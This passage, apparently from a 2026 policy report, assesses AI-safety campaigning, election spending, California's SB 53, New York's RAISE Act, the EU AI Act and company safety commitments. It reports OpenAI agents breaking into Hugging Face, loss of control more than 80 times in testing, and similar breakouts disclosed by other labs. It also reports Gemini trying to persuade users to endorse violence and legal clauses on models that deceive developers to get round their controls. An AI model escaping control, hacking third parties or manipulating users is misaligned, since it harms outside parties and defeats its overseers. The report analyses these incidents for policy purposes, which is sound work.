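|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York primary: $8.1 million against, about $15 million for | Lost | A strong rival with similar views on AI |
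| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate: $4.8 million for | Lost | National swing to Democrats |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana: $0.6 million for | Lost | National swing to Democrats |
| Four Democrats backed by Public First | All won | National swing to Democrats |
| Five Republicans backed by Public First | Four lost | National swing to Democrats |

The last two rows, which use the candidates Gage named, are the most informative. The same network backed all nine candidates, and party predicts the result in eight cases. If the network's money had a large effect, more of the Republicans should have won. A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed in such an election.

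Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The total is 11 defeats if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the swing to Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is the only one whose defeat the swing can't explain.

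### Did AI decide any votes?

Journalists who followed the campaign disagree about how much AI affected the vote. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI probably touched on issues that did, such as the economy and corruption. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives some of the credit to anger about data centres.

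Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent named AI as the country's most important problem. Both figures can be right, because a voter can count several issues as major factors but name only one as the most important problem. People also tend to agree that a subject matters when a pollster brings it up. Neither poll measured how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue. That number is probably much closer to 3 per cent than to 56, since most voters who disliked the AI industry had other reasons to choose the same party.

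Local ballots are the exception, because voters decided directly on AI's physical expansion. They went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures on data centres. But people can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or tax breaks, without having any view on losing control of AI. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Fewer data centres might slow the development of frontier models, but companies might also build elsewhere, or ration computing power by cutting back on safety research.

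Politicians thought the issue could help them in elections. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Most of these were about costs and corporate power, but one in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and his Republican opponent lost. Even Leading the Future gave $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

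So far, these changed decisions are mostly about what to say. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in the first months of 2027, but he made that forecast the morning after the election, before the new majority had agreed on anything. President Trump would also have to sign the law.

### Campaigns compared with events

Concern also rose because of events that no campaigner paid for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and other companies disclosed similar accidents during the summer. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Hashim and Irwin think these incidents and the backlash to them did much to make Leading the Future's positions untenable.

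People have good reason to trust such events more than advertisements. An accident is direct evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, at least for a time. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning has less to gain than a paid spokesperson. Senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon's warning, which made it harder to dismiss as a grievance.

Earlier spending still affected what the public learned from these events. The investigators who uncovered the scale of the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research, which philanthropists had funded for years. Funders can't control when an accident or a resignation happens, but they can support investigators and reporters in advance. This may well be a better use of money than advertising when no such event is in the news, though nobody has tested it.

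The timing makes it hard to separate the advertisements' effect on public concern from that of the incidents and the resignation. Pro-safety groups announced new donations and millions of dollars of new spending in October, soon after those events and probably partly because of them. Concern and campaign spending would therefore have risen together even if the advertisements had persuaded nobody.

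Campaign groups could test whether advertising has a lasting effect on voters by copying the experiment in Texas. They could advertise in 20 media markets chosen at random from 40, and survey voters in all 40 before the campaign and again two months after it ended. An event like Coxon's resignation would be news in every market, so any lasting difference between the two groups of markets would be due to the advertisements. The experiment would cost little compared with the $23 million that the two networks spent on one primary in New York.

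### Can raising the alarm backfire?

People who hear that a catastrophe is likely may conclude that nothing can prevent it. This fits the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that people turn away from thoughts of death. Campaigners can reply that a warning need not leave people feeling helpless if it suggests a specific action, such as asking a representative to support mandatory testing. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction did not distract survey participants from present harms, as some critics complain such talk does. But newspapers and legislatures have less room, so one subject can still crowd out another there.

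Repeated warnings may also lose their force if no catastrophe follows. A campaigner who says that disaster is certain by 2030 will lose credibility if it hasn't happened by 2031. A campaigner can put the risk at 10 per cent and still be credible after ten years without a disaster, but that message is less gripping. Funders who measure success by minutes watched will therefore tend to reward claims of certainty.

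Polarisation could do more lasting damage. Public First supported candidates of both parties so that neither would become identified with the issue, but most of the Republicans it supported lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. If they succeed, a Democratic Congress may pass stronger rules sooner, but a later Republican Congress may repeal them because they are associated with Democrats. For now, voters don't divide along party lines on the issue. Many Republican voters also oppose data centres, and a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. But Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan, which could force its opponents to choose a party as well.

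Warnings about powerful AI can also attract people who want to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had meant to warn people, had interested many of them in building general AI, helped the AI lab DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed provoking a critic, but others who took the risk seriously also founded AI companies, including Anthropic.

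This danger was greatest when few people believed that such systems were possible. By 2026 every large investor and government had heard of them, so another video or advertisement would tell potential builders very little. A warning aimed at officials might still do harm if they conclude that their country must build such systems first. Campaigners could test for this in message experiments by asking participants whether they want their government to slow AI down or to win the race.

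## Regulation: what the laws require and whether companies change

Public pressure can lower catastrophic risk if legislators turn it into rules that AI companies have to follow. Few legislators have the time or technical knowledge to write such rules alone, so donors pay for groups that draft bills and for experts who advise committees. Donors also pay for technical standards, which supply details that a short law leaves out, and for work that an understaffed regulator can't do itself. Such spending could have a large effect for its size, because most voters who want rules for AI companies have no opinion on details such as which accidents a company should report, or how soon, and so leave them to the people who write the rules.

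### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law of its kind. Three nonprofits sponsored it: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's sponsors usually help write it and organise its supporters. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener authored both bills.

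In his veto, Newsom agreed the problem was urgent but said any rules must rest on empirical evidence. He then set up a working group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. A month later Wiener announced, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he would write these ideas into SB 53, until then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing power.

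The California Senate's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) compared the two bills shortly before the final vote:

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | Publish one and follow it |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No release | No ban on release |
| Shutdown mechanism | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
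| Outside audit | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Existing state offices |

SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions as the technology changed. Under the final text, the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). The sponsors praised the attorney general's power in their letter of support, and the Senate's analysis still included that praise after amendments had removed the power.

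Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. He reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general laws.

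More than 40 organisations supported the bill, including Redwood Research and other groups that depend on philanthropic grants. Eight business associations opposed it, among them the California Chamber of Commerce. The state assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7.

The sponsors' share of the credit is uncertain. Newsom had appointed the working group himself, Wiener might well have tried again without them, and the largest companies had already published safety plans. But SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, prompted the report on which the sponsors based their successful bill. A donor who had judged them by the veto would have stopped funding them a year before they succeeded.

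### Money after the vote

SB 53 leaves many choices to the officials who carry it out. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), offers advice on several, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

By the time the report came out in November, one of its writers had joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and two had joined Coefficient Giving. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, had joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report had joined OpenAI. Paying for policy research can therefore supply staff who know the law well to regulators, but also to the companies they regulate.

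The regulators are small. California's justice department expected to need eight people for its part of the work, at about $2 million a year, and said it could not do it without extra funding. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, under which incident reports went to the attorney general. The $2 million is about a thousandth of what philanthropies expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

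The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for the largest models, also relies on outsiders. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the office lacked the capacity to test for some of the risks those rules cover. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave $500,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people, which both groups were doing for the AI Office. It gave another $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has written a standard format for test results so that officials can compare them across companies. CAISI has adopted the format.

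FAR.AI's earlier work had already changed Google's conduct. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked for the same thing directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. This happened before the grant and without any legal order, so it is better evidence of FAR.AI's skill than of the effect of the grant or the Act.

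Grants like these could displace public money. The European Union can afford to test AI models, and if the Commission would have paid for the same tests six months later, the grants only brought them forward. Having the tests sooner might still matter, because a regulator that starts without reliable tests may set a weak precedent with its first cases.

### How a rule could lower the risk

A company that publishes a safety plan voluntarily can drop it when a competitor gets ahead. SB 53 makes the plan binding for large developers, which face a fine if they break it. This lowers risk only if the plan contains a promise that would be inconvenient to keep, such as withholding a model that passes a certain test of biological skill.

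Incident reports can stop one company's accident from happening at another. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The companies evidently shared a weakness, and an early warning from any of them might have led the others to check. But companies can report only the incidents they notice, and California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

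Rules on risk assessment force a company to look for dangers before it acts. Most attention goes to assessments before release, but loss of control could begin with a model that only the company's staff use. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that such reports cover what the models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who makes the decisions. A summary missing any of these would be hard to judge. For example, a very capable model is much more dangerous if it can change the company's software without approval.

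Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides what it knows. It can work even if nobody uses it, since a manager who thinks staff might go to the attorney general has a reason not to hide a bad result.

An outside audit checks whether a company follows its plan and whether its evidence supports its claims. For example, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Those reviews were voluntary, and Anthropic could have vetoed some of them, which a company can't do when the law requires an audit.

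The experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues most favoured incident reporting, risk assessment before release, and outside audits. SB 53 requires the first two but not outside audits.

All these duties depend on penalties, and a fine deters a company only if it costs more than complying. Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year has promised to hold back a dangerous model, and keeping the promise for a month would cost it $500 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the company would save money by breaking its promise even if it were fined the maximum for a hundred violations. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for this company. It would expect to lose money by breaking its promise if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in three.

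### California, New York and Europe compared

The table lists the rules for the largest developers. The European entries combine the Act with its code of practice, a more detailed guide to compliance.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
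| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Part of the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
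| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses and reduces such risks. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, so a company could comply with an honest plan that accepts a large one. Article 55 of the EU Act goes further and requires providers to both assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost a company more than any fine. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

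*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company may ignore the European code and show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code's safety measures are familiar safeguards. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists examples such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and giving access first to vetted users. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds all of them.

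New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Department of Financial Services got broad power to write further rules. The law caps penalties at $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

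Illinois then used the same model but also required an independent third-party audit, which advocates had failed to get in California and New York. (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the bill as it left the legislature.) California's compromise therefore limited what New York required but gave Illinois a law to build on. A funder who helped write SB 53 could take some credit for the Illinois law, and perhaps some blame for the changes in New York.

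### What companies did already

Much of what SB 53 requires was already company practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frontier safety frameworks by mid-2024, more than a year before Newsom signed the bill. Supporters argued for the bill by telling legislators that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The law clearly led to this new document, but a company that already had a safety policy could write one like it without changing how it tests or releases models.

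The duty to report to the state is a bigger change, because before 2026 no company had to tell California about accidents or about risks from internal use. The protection for safety staff who speak up and the fines for breaking a published plan are also new.

Writing a promise into law can matter even if it changes nothing at first. Suppose a company that is free to abandon its safety plan has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year. The chance that it would do so within five years is about 41 per cent. A law that prevented this would make a difference, though for most of those years an observer would see no change in the company's behaviour.

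Companies can also weaken a plan without abandoning it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons. Without such a rule, outsiders have to compare old and new versions themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes of this kind.

There is little evidence so far that signing the European code made companies more open. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public bodies, compared the documentation of 39 models, 18 from companies that had signed. The signatories were more open about how people may use their models but no more open about training data or computing costs. Most signatories sell access to models through their own services and need rules of use anyway, whereas many of the others publish their models' weights. The difference in openness about use may therefore reflect the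 companies' businesses rather than the code.

Better evidence may come soon. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous and combine reports from different companies, so readers will learn how many incidents there were but probably not whether a particular report led to a fix. In Europe, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, a short time to investigate and fine a company.

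### The accident that SB 53 missed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face seven months after SB 53 took effect. A large Californian developer had actually lost control of its agents, yet the law did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack fell below the law's threshold.

The reason is that hundreds of agents breaking into another company's computers did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

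OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 August the company asked the state to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. That definition closely fits the July attack, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's safety research, because the sabotage would harm no third party at first. Such sabotage could be more dangerous than the attack.

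Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own policies, and recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

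According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The lawsuit could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine under SB 53 would, because Bonta has asked for an injunction, which could require the company to test its models differently. The lawsuit is also the clearest enforcement action so far against a frontier company over loss of control. But California could have brought it without SB 53, so the groups that sponsored the law can't count it among their results.

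Defenders of SB 53 can answer that a first law should gather evidence for later ones, which is how Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's purpose. In this case, though, the evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosure, Hugging Face and METR's investigators. SB 53's contribution was a law with a visible gap that legislators could amend.

They have started to do so. On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1, which the Secure AI Project and Encode are again sponsoring. Her page on *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) announces the bill. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place" and expects it to pass in a similar form.

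A second bill, SB 27, would go much further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, make them wait before using new models for that research, and set a minimum for their spending on safety and security. Mowshowitz supports it but expects serious objections, since it could slow the whole field. The spending minimum could bring in more money than philanthropy does, but companies could meet part of it by relabelling existing work, because much of their spending serves both safety and business.

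### Vague plans and missed models

Critics of disclosure laws expect companies to comply formally without changing what they do. SB 53's penalties can make this worse by discouraging specific commitments. A company can be penalized for breaking a promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain score, so its lawyers will tend to prefer a promise of "appropriate measures", which is much harder to break.

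Regulators can respond by setting minimum standards for how detailed a plan must be, and they can compare each plan with those of rival companies. Compulsory audits help less if the plan is vague, because an auditor who checks a company's conduct against an empty promise will find no violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator update them, a power that SB 53's drafters gave up.

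Thresholds based on computing power raise a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported critics' worry that such a threshold would capture ordinary models as computing power grew, while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training. If training efficiency tripled every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but California's officials would have to ask the legislature to change the law.

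### Moving away and sparing small firms

Companies could not escape these laws by moving their offices, although business groups often warn that strict rules will drive companies elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a company in Texas would still have to comply if it served New Yorkers. To avoid the three state laws, it would have to give up customers in states that produce about a quarter of American GDP. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center thinks many frontier companies will instead follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

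The warning applies more strongly to rules that slow development, like those in SB 27. A company willing to publish a report to keep its Californian customers might move its researchers to avoid a limit on its research. Foreign developers might also gain ground while American ones waited. And a state can do little about a model whose weights are already on the internet.

Rules can also protect large companies from small competitors, because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink with revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earned $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one that earned $50 billion. The state laws address this by exempting smaller developers from most duties, so a small company with a very dangerous model faces only light requirements. California's drafters assumed that only rich companies could build such models, but that assumption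 becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since endorsed the three states' common approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". The summer's accidents may have persuaded its leaders that the rules were necessary. It may also have changed its position because three similar laws cost a large company little and are much easier to follow than fifty different ones.

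### What Congress might do

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (law firm DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can start lawsuits and put pressure on states, but it can't repeal their laws, whereas Congress can override them.

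Members of both parties have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up a federal framework and block state and local laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft also requires an independent third-party assessment, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. Safety advocates could therefore gain mandatory third-party assessments nationwide but might lose AB 1 and SB 27.

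The choice depends on what the states would otherwise do. Suppose that the federal law would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9, and that new state laws would cut it to 0.8 if they passed and survived in court. The federal law is then the better choice unless the state laws have more than an even chance of doing both. Someone who thinks federal assessors would be weak, or that Congress would renew its block on state laws after three years, should prefer the federal law only if the state laws' chances are lower than that.

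Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and the new Congress doesn't meet until 3 January 2027. Several things make a law more likely. Democrats will control both houses, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among American states on published safety plans, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Some companies want action too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments would need to pass laws in 2027 defining the safe limits of AI development.

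Trump would still have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override him. His one concrete step on testing, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary for developers. He seems more likely to sign a bill that combines disclosure and some outside assessment with a temporary block on state rules than one that lets the government stop a release. If the first kind of bill passed, the largest companies would already meet most of its disclosure rules, and its effect on risk would depend mainly on who did the assessments and what happened when a company failed one.

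## Norm-building: voluntary commitments and shared expectations

A norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible developer does. Donors and governments pay for work on norms because companies in many countries can adopt one within months, long before their legislatures pass a law. Several duties in the new AI laws began as voluntary commitments by companies, and companies still mostly decide for themselves when to pause training or hold back a model.

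### How a promise can bind without a law

A norm has to be clear enough for people to tell when a company has broken it. Someone also has to watch for violations and point them out, and the company has to lose something as a result, such as recruits, customers or the trust of legislators.

In an essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that when people join the company because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them. He also objects that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, pushes others to race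 towards more powerful AI as well as better practices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a promise to hold back a model would cost a company $500 million, and that being caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost recruits, customers and goodwill. If the chance of being caught is 40 per cent, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $400 million, so the company gains by breaking it. A watchdog that raised the chance to 60 per cent would raise the expected loss to $600 million, and the promise would be worth keeping. But if few outsiders cared, and being caught cost only $300 million, the company would gain by breaking its promise even if monitoring made discovery certain.

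A norm can also gain legal force without a new law. In a negligence case, courts may treat common practice in an industry as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a company that falls below its competitors' standard is easier to sue.

Donors fund meetings where companies and governments agree on norms, experts who draft the norms, and groups that check whether companies comply. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and meeting organizers could apply as well as researchers and writers. The call cites as precedents Britain's safety institute, which other countries copied, and a meeting in Singapore where researchers from the United States, China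 and elsewhere agreed on research priorities. Such institutes and agreements are easier to find than a company that changed a decision because of them.

### From one company's policy to an international pledge

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, with stricter protections at each level. If a model's abilities outgrew the protections, Anthropic would pause training until the protections caught up. The nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, had developed much of the idea and advised the company. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

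ARC Evals, a small nonprofit, helped shape an Anthropic safety policy that two of the company's main competitors imitated within eight months. This is one of the better arguments for spending philanthropic money on norms. ARC Evals doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds, but each company chose its own.

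Four more companies signed the Seoul pledge later. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which had published theirs after Seoul. The pledge and its deadline probably led some of the nine to publish sooner. Others might have published anyway, because the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was about to require large developers to manage the same risks.

In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability at which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its Astra model came close to that level in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite the framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model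 had met the Critical threshold, which required stronger safeguards, and customers were using Astra by 11 September.

The threshold apparently had some effect, since OpenAI accepted a large computing load and published the rating. But the company set the threshold, judged when its model had crossed it, and revised the rules while the model was crossing it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards were adequate or merely ready in time for the launch.

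OpenAI has since proposed a norm for an earlier stage, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

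### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers and campaign groups have turned such commitments into scorecards. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared companies' twelve published safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*.

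| Scorecard | Method | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on 16 companies | OpenAI, 83% | Average just over 50%; 17% for protecting model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria applied to 12 frameworks | 35% | Lowest score 8% |
| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 | Experts graded 8 companies on 35 indicators | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI | C for Google DeepMind, D or D− for the rest |

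OpenAI's 83 per cent is compatible with the low marks for frameworks because many of the White House promises were easy to meet, such as publishing research or reporting a model's limitations, while Stelling and colleagues asked for things hardly any company has, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They calculate that a company could reach 52 per cent just by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. This result is useful to funders because a company can't easily dismiss a practice as impossible when a competitor already follows it.

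Scores based on public evidence partly measure how much a company discloses. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their model weights, but a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Scoring a company's framework can overstate its safety, because the company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. METR's staff at Anthropic can compare a written promise with what the company does, but no scorecard covers several companies at that depth.

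Outside groups can easily spot a missed deadline. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed, and news outlets repeated the complaint. xAI published the final version in August. The criticism may have helped, but the EU's rules for large models also took effect that month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code. To show that criticism changes what companies do, a scorecard's makers would need to find a company that acted after being criticized when no legal deadline was near.

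### When companies weaken a promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May, citing unnamed sources, that the research team had never received it. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise while the team existed, because OpenAI published no figures on how it used its computing power.

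Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. The dispute was possible because the commitments required openness about safety but set no deadline for reporting on each model.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it lower its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to disclose any reduction publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. This clause weakens the norm just when it is most needed, because one careless competitor could release the others from their promises.

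Anthropic then gave up the central promise of its 2023 policy. Billy Perrigo reported in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that from February the company would no longer commit to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind. It would consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed. Outsiders now have much more to examine, but they can no longer hold the company to a clear rule about when to stop training.

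### Why companies paused in 2026

Nine months after dropping that rule, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for others to do the same. OpenAI had already interrupted its work several times. No law required any of these decisions, so they are a good test of what else restrains companies.

| 2026 | What stopped | Reason the company gave | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
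| Summer | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | To secure its research environments and extend monitoring | Hugging Face attack, worried staff |
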